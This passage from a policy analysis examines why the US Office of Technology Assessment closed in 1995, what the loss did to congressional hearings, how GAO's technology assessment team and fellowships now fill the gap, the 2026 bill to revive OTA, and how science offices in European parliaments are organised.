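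The Senate was less sympathetic. Its appropriations committee objected that absorbing OTA would harm CRS, which worked very differently. On 20 July the full Senate voted 54 to 45 against another rescue plan, even though two senior Republicans, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, had co-sponsored it. The plan would have given OTA $15 million and eventually merged it with GAO and the Government Printing Office, as AIP's FYI reported in *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995). A week later negotiators from the two chambers agreed to close OTA. Members then had to accept or reject the whole legislative branch budget, so they could not vote on OTA separately again.

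OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Its staff spent the last months trying to finish what they had started. They expected to release 60 to 65 reports that year, compared with the usual 50 or so, according to *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, a New York Times report (Leary, 1995). They photocopied some reports because there was no time to print them, and abandoned others, including a study of how to protect against terrorists with weapons of mass destruction.

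Congress ended OTA's funding but never repealed the 1972 act that created it. The office therefore still exists in law, and Congress could reopen it by providing money and appointing a new board. Several members have since tried to reopen it. Because Congress closed OTA through a spending bill, it never had to decide whether it still wanted the early warning of new technologies' possible effects that the act described.

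Accounts of the closure give different figures for the size of OTA's staff. Fazio (1995), the Democrat who led the defence of OTA in the House, counts only the 143 permanent employees in his speech *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996*. The newsletter's figure of 190 probably includes temporary staff and perhaps some contractors. Leary's figure of 130 "professionals" leaves out support staff. Houghton thanked "more than 200" people in a farewell speech, a number close to the official peak of 210 in 1993.

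### The case against OTA and Houghton's defence

Packard mainly argued that OTA duplicated work done elsewhere. CRS had a science division and GAO had technical staff, so he thought Congress could do without a separate office. He acknowledged that OTA had "done a good job" and employed good professionals, but thought they could do the same work elsewhere. Mack added that private bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences could fill any gap.

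Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, replied that GAO employed auditors, not scientists, and that CRS was busy answering members' requests. He added that these agencies were likely to face cuts or extra duties of their own. The Congressional Record (1995) for September shows that the final bill did take $75 million from GAO, the start of a 25 percent reduction over two years. Congress was asking GAO to do some of OTA's work while removing many of the staff who might have done it.

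Critics also repeated the complaint that OTA's reports came too late. Roger Herdman, its last director, admitted they sometimes did, but said his staff would testify or write an interim report if a committee asked. The charge of political bias was less prominent in the public debate. Even the 1984 Heritage Foundation paper that attacked OTA's work on missile defence said that the office performed "an important function for Congress," and it asked for a review rather than abolition.

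Houghton agreed with his party about reducing government but thought it was choosing its cuts badly. The usual argument was that Congress no longer needed OTA because information had become plentiful. Houghton believed this abundance made an "honest broker" more necessary, since much of the advice members received came from people with an agenda. James Moran, a Virginia Democrat, likewise warned that Congress would rely more on "high-priced lobbyists" for industries such as telecommunications.

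Other defenders argued that OTA paid for itself. Fazio told the House that OTA's study of computers at the Social Security Administration had saved an estimated $368 million, enough to run the office for almost 17 years. He did not explain the estimate, and it is hard to know what the agency would have bought without OTA's advice. But if the study saved even a small part of that sum, closing OTA would have been a poor way to save money.

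### Why OTA, and why in 1995?

The need to save money doesn't explain the closure. The House bill was $26 million below its spending limit, so the House could have restored OTA's entire $22 million budget without exceeding the limit. The final bill was $115 million below its target.

The symbolism of the cut probably mattered more. Republicans wanted to show voters that Congress would share in the sacrifices it was asking of others, and closing a whole agency was clearer proof than trimming several. This appealed to some Democrats too. Tim Roemer of Indiana said he was voting for a legislative spending bill for the first time, and listed the cut to OTA among the "tough choices" he was supporting. In *Pay Freeze and Staff Cuts Needed to Perfect Reformist Legislative Appropriation Bill*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Greenberg (1995) praised the bill for abolishing "unnecessary offices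 and functions."

Partisan distrust also played a part, though it is hard to say how large. According to a 2004 article in The New Atlantis, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Republicans opposed reviving OTA mainly because they believed it was biased. But Republicans were divided. They held a majority in the House, so Houghton's amendment could not have passed without some of their votes, and its supporters included Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative. John Gibbons, the former OTA director, blamed an "anti-science mentality" among some members. By then he was President Clinton's science adviser, so he was not a neutral observer of the new majority.

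OTA also had few people to defend it. Congressional Quarterly wrote in February 1995 that it had "no large, protective constituency, so it's an easy kill." As Gibbons put it, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Because ordinary members could not request studies, most never dealt with OTA. Fazio began his defence by introducing it to colleagues who might not have heard much about it.

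The new majority was willing to spend more on nonpartisan experts whose work it wanted. The same bill gave the Congressional Budget Office an extra $1.1 million and 13 more staff to estimate the costs that federal laws imposed on states. Republicans had made those estimates a priority, and a law passed earlier that year depended on them.

### Did OTA close for lack of demand?

In *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Erica Goldman argues that weak demand was the decisive problem. She uses three terms from David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who study how science influences decisions. Advice is credible if its users believe the evidence and reasoning are sound. It is legitimate if they think the people who produced it treated competing interests fairly. It is salient if it bears on a decision its users face and arrives in time to help. A careful report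 by a balanced panel can be credible and legitimate but not salient if it answers a question nobody in Congress is asking.

Goldman thinks OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but "never salience," and closed because too few members of Congress used it. By her account, the office gained trust by distancing itself somewhat from politicians. In its early years, OTA's board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board later stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing advisory panels, and by 1988 an Associated Press headline called OTA a "nonpartisan player."

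The record supports much of this, but "never" is too strong. Houghton's farewell speech, *In Memoriam* (1995), says that OTA served 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year and, at its busiest, testified more than once a week. According to Fazio, committee leaders from both parties jointly requested 85 percent of OTA's 21 major reports in 1994. The polygraph report was clearly salient to the committees that wrote the 1988 act.

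Only a small group in Congress seems to have paid much attention to OTA. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You counted 55 requests between 1990 and 1995 from the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space and Technology Committee combined, and one from the Small Business Committee. The Republicans who took over as chairs in 1995 had less experience with OTA.

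However, weak demand can't explain why OTA closed in 1995. The office had just as narrow a base in the 1980s, when Congress steadily increased its budget. The promise to cut Congress's own spending then put every support agency at risk, and the lack of loyal users best explains why OTA closed while GAO only shrank. Distrust may have made Republican leaders more determined to close OTA, since they kept opposing it after a majority of the House had voted to keep a cheaper version.

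Cash and colleagues found that efforts to improve one of the three qualities usually weaken the others, and OTA's request rule may be an example. The office worked for committee leaders from both parties, which protected it from the demands of individual members but also left hundreds of them with no personal reason to save it.

### Treating the closure as an experiment

Peter Blair and other OTA insiders can describe how the office helped committees, but they can't show what those committees would have done without it. Comparing committees that used OTA heavily with those that used it little, before and after the closure, offers a partial test.

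Researchers call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. Suppose committee A used OTA heavily and committee B rarely did. Before the closure, researchers made up 10 percent of A's witnesses and 6 percent of B's. Afterwards, they made up 7 percent and 5 percent. A's share fell by three percentage points, but B's also fell by one, even though B had rarely used OTA. Subtracting B's change from A's gives the estimated effect of the closure, a drop of two percentage points.

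The calculation is right only if A's share would also have dropped by one point had OTA stayed open. If A got a new chair who disliked academics and would have cut their share by three points anyway, the closure had no effect, but the calculation would still attribute two points of the drop to it.

Ban, Park and You (2024) used this method to study committee witnesses in *Congressional Capacity and the Search for Specialized Information*, a chapter of *Hearings on the Hill*. The article version of their research covers about 10,000 House hearings on legislation from 1987 to 2000. It compares the two committees that had used the office heavily, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee, with the rest of the House's committees. Ban and colleagues measured the percentage of witnesses at each hearing who came from universities and think tanks. They adjusted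 for the subject of the hearing, whether it concerned a particular bill, and whether a subcommittee held it.

The table gives the difference between the two groups in each Congress, relative to what it had been in 1987–88.

| Congress | Change in the exposed committees' share of research witnesses, relative to other committees (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1989–90 | +0.1 |
| 1991–92 | +0.4 |
| 1993–94 | +0.6 |
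| 1995–96 | −4.6 |
| 1997–98 | −1.7 |
| 1999–2000 | −3.7 |

The small changes before 1995 are statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes it more believable that the two groups would have continued to move together without the closure. All three later drops are statistically significant. Research witnesses had averaged 7.3 percent before the closure. Relative to that average, the smallest drop is 24 percent, which Ban and colleagues report as the minimum effect, and the largest is 63 percent.

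These percentages look large because researchers were a small share of witnesses to begin with. A typical hearing had about ten witnesses, so the estimates range from roughly one fewer researcher every six hearings to one fewer every two. The two exposed committees also seem to have called more researchers than other committees before 1995, so if the 7.3 percent is an average for the whole House, the relative fall in those committees was smaller than 24 to 63 percent.

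After losing their in-house experts, the two committees invited fewer outside scientists, at least relative to the other committees, although they might have been expected to invite more. Ban and colleagues suggest that OTA's staff had helped committees find suitable experts and make sense of conflicting advice. If so, OTA added to the committees' absorptive capacity as well as their technical capacity, and outside experts could not simply replace it.

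In 1995, members promised that Congress would get its technical advice from other sources. At a 2006 hearing, Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, recalled that Congress had expected to rely on committee hearings, the Congressional Research Service (CRS), local experts, think tanks and the National Academy of Sciences, according to AIP's FYI. Holt said Congress had "not gotten what we need." An analysis cited by CRS found that Congress turned to the National Academies more often at first, but soon returned to its earlier level of use.

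### Could something else explain the drop?

OTA's closure was one of many changes in 1995. On its first day, the new majority voted to cut House committee staff, who find, invite and prepare witnesses, by a third. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of these cuts only if they affected every committee's choice of witnesses equally, which they may not have. Finding a good chemist probably takes more work than finding a trade association with an office in Washington, so the same cut would have made it harder for a committee that needed chemists to find witnesses. Ban and colleagues suggest that the staff cuts may have prevented the exposed committees from making up for the loss of OTA. Their estimate is therefore best read as the combined effect of losing OTA and losing staff.

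New committee chairs are another possible cause. Robert Walker, the critic of OTA's late reports, took over the Science Committee in 1995 and may have wanted different witnesses. Only two committees were exposed, so one chair's preferences could account for much of the result. The gap persisted after Walker left Congress at the start of 1997, so he can't be the whole explanation, although Republicans still chose the chairs. Standard statistical tests also tend to overstate certainty when so few groups are exposed to a change.

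The timing also casts doubt on how much of the decline was due to OTA's closure. The largest drop came in 1995–96, but OTA was still open for the first nine months of that period and was publishing faster than usual. The new chairs and smaller staffs were already in place in January 1995. Comparing hearings from before and after the end of September 1995 would help separate the effect of losing OTA from the effects of these earlier changes.

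The study also classifies witnesses by employer rather than expertise. A law professor and a think tank's tax specialist both count as research witnesses, but an engineer from Ford does not. The chapter's summary describes a decline in "technical and scientific witnesses," but the decline it measured was in witnesses from universities and think tanks.

A smaller study, *Scientific Advice to the House*, compared hearings on space budgets, hazardous waste and global warming before and after OTA closed. It found fewer witnesses after the closure, but more with Republican ties, and concluded that global warming had become the most politicised of the three subjects. This evidence is much weaker, because witness numbers had been falling across Congress since the 1980s and a new Republican majority would naturally invite more Republicans.

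This evidence suggests that the changes of 1995, including the loss of OTA, probably reduced the share of researchers among the witnesses who testified to the committees that had used OTA most. Ban and colleagues did not examine whether the bills from these committees had worse definitions, set impossible requirements or needed more corrections. The committees may also still have read the work of professors they did not invite.

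### The usual anecdotes

People who want to revive OTA often cite stories of Congress mishandling technology after 1995. These stories can show that lawmakers were confused, but it is much harder to show that OTA would have helped.

The Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send minors "indecent" material online, became law in February 1996, about four months after OTA closed. Most of its text was in place before the closure. Senator James Exon introduced the proposal in February 1995, the Senate approved it by 84 votes to 16 in June, and negotiators settled the final wording after OTA closed. The Supreme Court struck down the law's main provisions in 1997, partly because the terms were vague and partly because most people who posted material online had no practical way to check a reader's age, a technical obstacle that an expert might have pointed out. The case is better evidence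 that having an expert office does not stop Congress from passing a technically weak law than that closing OTA led to one.

In July 2001 the House debated a ban on human cloning. Representative Louise Slaughter said "We simply do not know enough," and her fellow Democrat Peter Deutsch said the House was less informed on cloning than on any other issue in his nine years there. Agres reports in *Informing Congress* that Holt saw the debate as a reason to bring OTA back. The debate is good evidence that some members felt they lacked expert help. But Deutsch was also promoting a rival bill that would have allowed cloning for research, so he had a reason to call the majority uninformed. Much of the dispute was about the moral status of embryos, which a technology assessment could have described but not settled.

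The piracy bills of 2011 and 2012 are a stronger example. The Stop Online Piracy Act and a similar Senate bill would have let courts order internet providers to block foreign websites by interfering with the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Network engineers warned that users could easily get around the blocks, and that blocking would conflict with a new security system designed to detect such interference. At a committee meeting on the House bill in December 2011, several members admitted they did not understand the technology, and one suggested bringing in "the nerds." In January 2012, the sponsors agreed to remove the blocking provisions, shortly before a mass online protest stopped both bills.

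A technical adviser could well have caught this problem before the bills were introduced. But prominent engineers had published their warning in May 2011, five months before the House bill appeared, and the sponsors had either failed to use it or chosen not to. OTA might not have changed that, because the obvious person to request a study would have been Lamar Smith, who sponsored the House bill and chaired the committee responsible for it. The bills also never became law, so they are better evidence of how bills are drafted than of the quality of enacted laws.

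The best-known story comes from April 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to Congress about the misuse of users' data. Senator Orrin Hatch asked how the company could survive if its users did not pay. Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads," and many viewers took the exchange as proof that Congress did not understand the internet. Hatch may have already known the answer, as senators often do when they ask questions, and he had co-sponsored the 1995 plan to save OTA. The hearing was not about a particular bill, so it is weak evidence of how Congress writes laws. OTA's job was to inform committees rather than to prepare each senator for televised questioning.

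## How much technical expertise does the US Congress have now?

The House of Representatives has far fewer committee staff than it had before 1995, while the Senate has slightly more. These counts don't show how many of the staff understand technology. The most easily identified group of technical staff is a team at GAO that has taken over much of OTA's role.

### House committees never recovered

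Neither chamber publishes an official count of its employees, so researchers at CRS count the names in telephone directories. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen 2023) covers the House, and *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin 2023) covers the Senate.

| Where staff work | 1977 | 1984 | 1994 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House committees | 1,891 | 1,974 | 1,947 | 1,170 (2023) |
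| House members' Washington offices | 4,166 | 4,116 | 3,628 | 3,707 (2023) |
| House members' district offices | 2,390 | 2,933 | 3,657 | 2,973 (2023) |
| Senate committees | 1,084 | 1,191 | 1,094 | 1,194 (2022) |
| Senators' Washington offices | 2,068 | 2,430 | 2,474 | 2,507 (2022) |
| Senators' state offices | not listed | not listed | 1,352 | 1,655 (2022) |

These figures are approximate. Directories can miss people or list them twice, and for years before 2020, Petersen estimated the size of House members' offices from a sample of 45.

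House committees went from 1,947 staff in 1994 to 1,258 a year later, and they have shrunk a little more since. Committees and members' Washington offices, where most of the work on bills happens, together employed 6,057 people in 1977 and 4,877 in 2023, a fall of about a fifth. District staff, who mostly help constituents, grew by about a quarter over the same period.

Senate committees also lost staff in 1995 but have made up the loss, though not necessarily by hiring technologists. Almost half of their staff growth between 2020 and 2022 came from the Foreign Relations Committee, which went from 60 staff to 105.

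The support agencies are smaller too. GAO had about 5,000 employees in the mid-1980s, and its 2026 budget funds the equivalent of 3,353 full-time staff. CRS had about 860 employees in the mid-1980s and has had roughly 600 in recent years.

Recent budgets have widened the gap between the chambers. For the 2026 financial year, Senate committees other than Appropriations received $222.4 million, an increase of 17.6 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). The equivalent House committees requested a 12.5 percent increase and received 2.3 percent. The allowance for House members' own offices stayed at $850 million, so it buys less as prices and wages rise.

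House offices have responded by replacing junior staff with interns. Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* uses payroll records that his company, HillClimbers, sorts by job type. Two of the usual first jobs in Congress, staff assistant and legislative correspondent or aide, fell from about 1,883 posts in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025. Interns and other temporary staff now provide about 19 percent of House offices' working capacity. Only 13 percent of interns since 2009 have stayed in the House or come back, so the House loses most of what interns learn about a subject when they leave after a few months.

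### Nobody counts the engineers

There seems to be no public count of congressional staff with scientific or technical training. Staff directories list names and offices. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* (2025) reports pay by job title, covering 17 titles in members' offices and 13 on committees. But a "professional staff member" on a science committee might have a doctorate in physics or a degree in politics. Counting the staff with technical training would mean reading thousands of CVs and deciding, for example, whether a biology degree from 1998 makes someone an expert on gene editing.

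Indirect evidence suggests the number is low. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that there is "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right." He said aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Hammond's organisation trains conservative staff in AI policy, so it benefits from the belief that they need training. But the aides' requests also suggest that some offices have nobody in-house to ask.

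Congress has trouble recruiting specialists because it can't match the salaries and shares offered by the companies that build AI systems and chips, which employ many of the people who understand these technologies best. It also has trouble keeping them. The *Congressional Capacity Brief*, an earlier staff survey, found that roughly half of the staff who planned to move to the private sector wanted to become lobbyists. An aide who spends three years learning how data networks work may then lobby for a network company.

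Even the committees that write technology law probably have few specialists in each subject. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had 88 staff in 2023, including lawyers, press officers and clerks, to cover telecommunications, data privacy, health care, energy and the environment.

### GAO takes over technology assessment

GAO first tried technology assessment in 2002, seven years after OTA closed, with a study of how border officials could use fingerprints and other biometrics. The work stayed small until 2019, when GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA). According to Transformer, the team has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Some of them audit federal science programmes, so the number working on technology assessments is lower.

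| | OTA in the early 1990s | STAA in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 200, including temporary staff | More than 100, including auditors |
| Main output | About 20 new projects a year | 44 assessments since 2019, including unfinished ones |
| Shorter products | One-page summaries, briefings, testimony | Two-page "spotlights," trend papers, briefings |
| Who can ask for a full study | Committee leaders, plus OTA's own board and director | Mainly committee leaders, or Congress as a whole through legislation |
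| Who is in charge | Twelve members of Congress, half from each party, and a director | The comptroller general, whom the president appoints |

*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), a statement to Congress by GAO's acting head, lists the 44 assessments, or about six a year. Eight concern artificial intelligence, and others cover fusion energy, cloud seeding and brain-computer interfaces. OTA started more than three times as many projects a year with about twice the staff, but it had no auditing duties, and some of its projects produced only a background paper.

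STAA has not solved the problem of late reports. Its assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment came out in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. The two-page spotlights are a sensible response, since most aides only had time for OTA's summaries. But a spotlight explains a technology in general terms, and an aide drafting a bill needs specifics, such as whether a particular definition covers spreadsheets.

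Members can ask GAO for informal help with questions like that. According to Brown, GAO gave "technical assistance" more than 640 times in the 2025 financial year, through briefings, data analysis and comments on bills. About a third of these cases concerned the law on government spending, and Brown does not say how many involved science or technology. GAO's staff also hold weekly information sessions on science and technology in a House office building. Ordinary members thus have somewhat better access to STAA than they had to OTA, although committee leaders still decide most of what STAA studies in depth.

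STAA does a little of the early warning that Emilio Daddario wanted from OTA. Its first trend paper, in 2025, covered gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics, and a second covered neural implants, general-purpose robots and removing debris from orbit. This can only be a small part of STAA's work, because congressional requests and legal mandates take up at least 95 percent of GAO's resources.

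The biggest difference from OTA is who controls the office. GAO's leader is a presidential appointee with a 15-year term. The long term gives GAO considerable protection, but some members of Congress are still uneasy. In July 2025 Senator Patty Murray proposed an amendment to let the legislative branch choose the heads of GAO and the Library of Congress, which contains CRS. She withdrew it after debate.

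OTA's board also gave a dozen members a personal stake in its work. STAA has no such board, and nobody in Congress has to defend STAA's choice of subjects to colleagues. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that STAA was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA.

### Did STAA shape the CHIPS Act?

Some of STAA's supporters credit its policy options with shaping the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The act provided about $50 billion to support computer chip manufacturing in the United States and authorised many research programmes.

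The claim is weak for the chip subsidies. Congress had already created the subsidy programme in a defence act that became law in January 2021, and the 2022 act mainly supplied the money. GAO's list of technology assessments also doesn't include one on chip manufacturing.

STAA could more plausibly have influenced the research programmes, some of which concern quantum computing and communications. GAO had published an assessment of quantum technology in 2021, with policy options such as training more specialists. But universities, companies and federal agencies were asking for similar things, and an option as general as more training could match almost any research bill.

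Proving that STAA influenced the act would take evidence like that for the polygraph act, where a Senate committee quoted OTA's finding. A clause that appeared in a GAO assessment before it appeared in any bill would also be good evidence. Without either, the match between STAA's options and the act shows only that both dealt with the same problems.

GAO's audits have a clearer effect on legislation than its technology assessments. Brown writes that the 2026 spending bills contained more than 30 provisions based on GAO's findings and recommendations. Her detailed examples, such as new limits on how states finance Medicaid and a permanent arrangement for sharing death records, come from GAO's work on government programmes, and she does not credit any of them to a technology assessment. An audit usually ends with a specific recommendation that a lawmaker can copy into a bill, while STAA, like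 OTA, offers options, so its influence is harder to see and perhaps weaker.

### A science team inside a political fight

GAO's budget request lists costs by type, not by team, so it does not show what STAA costs. GAO's 2026 budget allows about $221,000 for each full-time employee's pay and benefits. At that average, 100 people would cost about $22 million, the same as OTA's budget when it closed. Transformer puts OTA's last budget at $45 million in today's money.

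The team depends on GAO's overall funding, which has become a partisan issue. For 2026, GAO asked for $934 million. The House Appropriations Committee approved $415.4 million, a cut of nearly half, and voted 33 to 27 against an amendment to restore the money. The Senate did not agree to the cut, and the final act kept both GAO and CRS at the previous year's funding, $811.9 million and $136.1 million respectively.

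The advocacy group CSRL warned in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress* that the House figure would have put about 2,200 GAO jobs at risk and might have ended GAO's technology assessments. CSRL wants Congress to revive OTA, so it had a reason to stress the danger. But a cut of that size would have forced GAO to drop some kinds of work, and GAO could not have dropped the many audits that the law requires.

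The committee tried again the following year, voting 34 to 28 on 20 May 2026 for a bill that would give GAO $611.9 million in 2027, $200 million less than in 2026 and about $248 million less than GAO had requested. Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026) notes that the White House had targeted GAO for investigating the administration's refusal to spend money that Congress had approved. The cut would also affect STAA's staff, whose reports on hydrogen or water sensors had nothing to do with that dispute.

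Even GAO's full request of $860 million would pay for the equivalent of 3,210 full-time staff, 10 percent fewer than at the end of 2024, because its budget has been flat since that year while wages and health insurance have become more expensive. GAO hopes AI tools will help the remaining staff work faster.

### Strengthen GAO or build a separate office?

In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which had surveyed members and staff about the technical help they wanted, recommended strengthening GAO and CRS and adding a small advisory office rather than creating a new OTA. This plan would use institutions that members already knew, and it addressed Congress's difficulty absorbing advice as well as the supply of reports.

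The idea of a congressional advisory office returned in July 2026, when the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up, published a proposal for one. Its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) describes an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor that would direct members' questions to the right person at CRS or STAA, do its own research where neither could help, hold monthly off-the-record briefings with outside experts, and keep a database of science fellows. The office does not exist yet, and the commission was still looking for members to sponsor the plan when it was published.

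Such an office could save aides a lot of time, especially those who don't know which agency to call. But it would add little knowledge, because its top two officials would come from CRS and STAA, which would each lose an experienced person. Another weakness is that one party could often choose the adviser alone, since the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would make the choice together, and both normally belong to their chamber's majority party.

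Reformers including Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation and Daniel Schuman, who has long campaigned for a better-resourced Congress, want a separate technology office. They argue in part that neither GAO nor CRS has the right role. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* points out that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes, while CRS has to answer quickly on every subject before Congress. A dedicated office could both answer questions about new technologies quickly and study them in depth. Erica Goldman, the federation's policy director, adds that members are more likely to trust evidence if both parties help run the office that produces it.

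The first argument has become less convincing as STAA has grown, because its work now covers subjects such as fusion energy and orbital debris, which go well beyond existing government programmes. Goldman's argument about trust is better, and GAO's budget troubles support it, because a separate office would not suffer for GAO's investigations of the White House. But a small office is easy to abolish. In 1995 Congress closed OTA and only cut GAO, and in 2025 GAO had enough support to survive an attempt to halve its budget. Graves estimates that a modern equivalent of OTA would cost close to $100 million a year, and the next majority that wanted to show it could save money would be tempted to cut a new agency of that size.

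Congress could also spend the money on committee staff. An engineer on a committee's staff can sit with the drafters and know which compromises are politically possible, which would be hard for anyone at GAO. But committee staff work for the chair or the senior minority member, so the other party has less reason to trust them, and staff can lose their jobs after an election.

### Experts on loan

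For now, congressional offices that want a technologist often bring one in temporarily through a fellowship. TechCongress provides fellows, as does the Horizon Fellowship, which places specialists in AI and biotechnology in federal agencies as well as Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has helped place scientists in Congress since the 1970s. Private donors provide much of the funding for these programs.

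In 2023 critics objected that Horizon depended on money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who had also invested in the AI company Anthropic. They feared that Horizon's fellows would steer lawmakers towards the catastrophic dangers of AI, the grant-maker's main concern, and away from present harms such as discrimination. The same year, AAAS placed a group of AI fellows with funding from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, all of which had a direct interest in AI legislation.

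Horizon replied that its fellows hold a range of views and that it does not direct their work. AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows were placed. These are reasonable safeguards against donors who want to give orders, but donors can also influence Congress by choosing which subjects to fund. If they pay for ten AI fellows and no water engineers, Congress will be better informed about AI than about water, even if every fellow is neutral.

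A fellow is still less worrying than a lobbyist, because the office chooses whether to take a fellow, supervises the work, and can ignore the advice. Kosar thinks the fellowships do more good than harm, particularly when they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress is "leaning on the tech private sector" for knowledge when it could hire technical staff itself. Part of his answer is that voters think Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to argue for more.

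### The Congressional Office of Technology bill

On 29 October 2026 five members of the House, led by Mark Takano of California, introduced H.R. 10946, which would reopen OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Four are Democrats (Takano, Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster) and one, Jay Obernolte, is a Republican. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). It could employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year.

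Earlier versions of the bill all failed. The 2019 version had 51 Democratic sponsors and only one from outside the party, and it died in committee (LegiScan, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, 2019). A 2022 version had 31 Democratic co-sponsors and no Republicans (AIP's FYI, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, 2022). A 2023 Senate bill had one Republican co-sponsor. Obernolte's support is therefore unusual, but one Republican's support does not give the bill a majority.

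Takano and his allies have tried to correct OTA's weaknesses through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023). Under the bill, any member, not only a committee leader, could request a study, and the office would try to accept equal numbers of requests from each party. Its staff could brief members and help with bills without waiting for the board's approval. The leaders of both parties in each chamber would jointly appoint the board, which would hold a yearly meeting where any member could suggest subjects.

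The two-week deadline in the new bill is meant to avoid OTA's slowness, but may not fit well with employing people for a year at a time. Nobody can do much new research in two weeks, so a good answer depends on what the staff already know and how well they understand Congress. A newly arrived chemist might need months to learn what a committee can use. Experts on leave from industry would also bring the conflicts of interest that critics see in the fellowships, unless the office kept them away from questions that affected their employers.

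In the sponsors' announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026), Casten says he feels able to judge energy technologies but not cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. Foster is a physicist, and Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. Such members probably lead the campaign because people who know one technical field well are more likely to notice what they don't know about others. But the office would last only if members with no technical background also supported it, and so far there is little sign that they are asking for it.

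The bill specifies no funding. According to Will, the most recent request was for $6 million, about as much as Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in 2025. A typical OTA project would cost about $2 million at today's prices, so $6 million would pay for about three a year, with nothing left for quick answers. The office could do more if it mostly gave short briefings, but it would still be much smaller than STAA.

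As of 2 November the bill had not moved beyond its introduction, with about two months left in the session. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

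## How do science offices in other parliaments work, and what have they changed?

Congress has argued for three decades about whether to reopen OTA. Several European parliaments have set up their own science offices, partly inspired by OTA, and most have kept them through many changes of government. Their members had much the same complaint as members of Congress. In the early 1980s, for example, French legislators found that they could not judge their government's plans for nuclear power, space and cable television without relying on the government itself.

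Many of these offices belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), founded in 1990. Grunwald (2026), in *Science Advice to Parliaments*, counts 13 full members and 12 associates, including the United States.

### Who writes the reports?

The French, British and German offices differ most in who does the writing. At France's OPECST (Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques), members of parliament write the reports. At Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), a small staff and visiting doctoral students do the writing. In Germany, an outside research institute runs the Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB) under contract.

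| | OPECST (France) | POST (Britain) | TAB (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1983 | 1989 | 1990 |
| Who is in charge | 18 deputies and 18 senators, in proportion to party strength, with 24 scientists as advisers | A parliamentary official, with a board of MPs, peers and outside experts as advisers | The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, under a five-year contract with the Bundestag |
| Who does the work | Members, with help from officials, scientific advisers and consultants | 13 permanent staff and about 30 doctoral students a year | About ten researchers, plus outside experts |
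| Typical product | Reports of several hundred pages in 6 to 18 months; four-page notes in a few weeks | Briefings of up to 3,600 words in three to six months | Studies with policy options, and some shorter papers |
| Who can ask for a study | A committee or the governing bureau of either chamber; party leaders, 60 deputies or 40 senators can apply through the bureau | Members, their staff and parliamentary teams can suggest topics | Any committee or party group |

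These are small offices by American standards. India Education Diary's *Karlsruhe Institute of Technology To Support The Bundestag For Another Five Years*, apparently a reprint of the institute's press release, puts TAB's budget at about €2.6 million a year. TAB handles roughly eight projects a year, so that is at most about €325,000 per project, a fraction of what OTA typically spent. An old profile of POST in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* gives direct costs of about £500,000 a year, but POST had only six specialists then. OPECST's leaflet (2023) gives neither its budget nor its staff numbers.

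OPECST appoints authors for each request from among its own members. They usually work in pairs made up of a deputy and a senator, one from the majority and the other from the opposition. They interview scientists, companies and campaigners, and can hire consultants for particular questions. They can also inspect the sites and papers of any state body, except on matters of defence and state security. In 2011, two of them made unannounced visits to nuclear power stations.

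The members writing a report then add conclusions and recommendations, often in a form that other members can use directly in a bill or a budget debate. The whole office votes on whether to publish, usually unanimously. OPECST relies on agreement between political opponents for its credibility, whereas OTA tried to stay neutral by mostly avoiding recommendations. This agreement gives a report some weight in parliament, even among members who have not read it, but authors who need each other's consent may leave out points on which they disagree.

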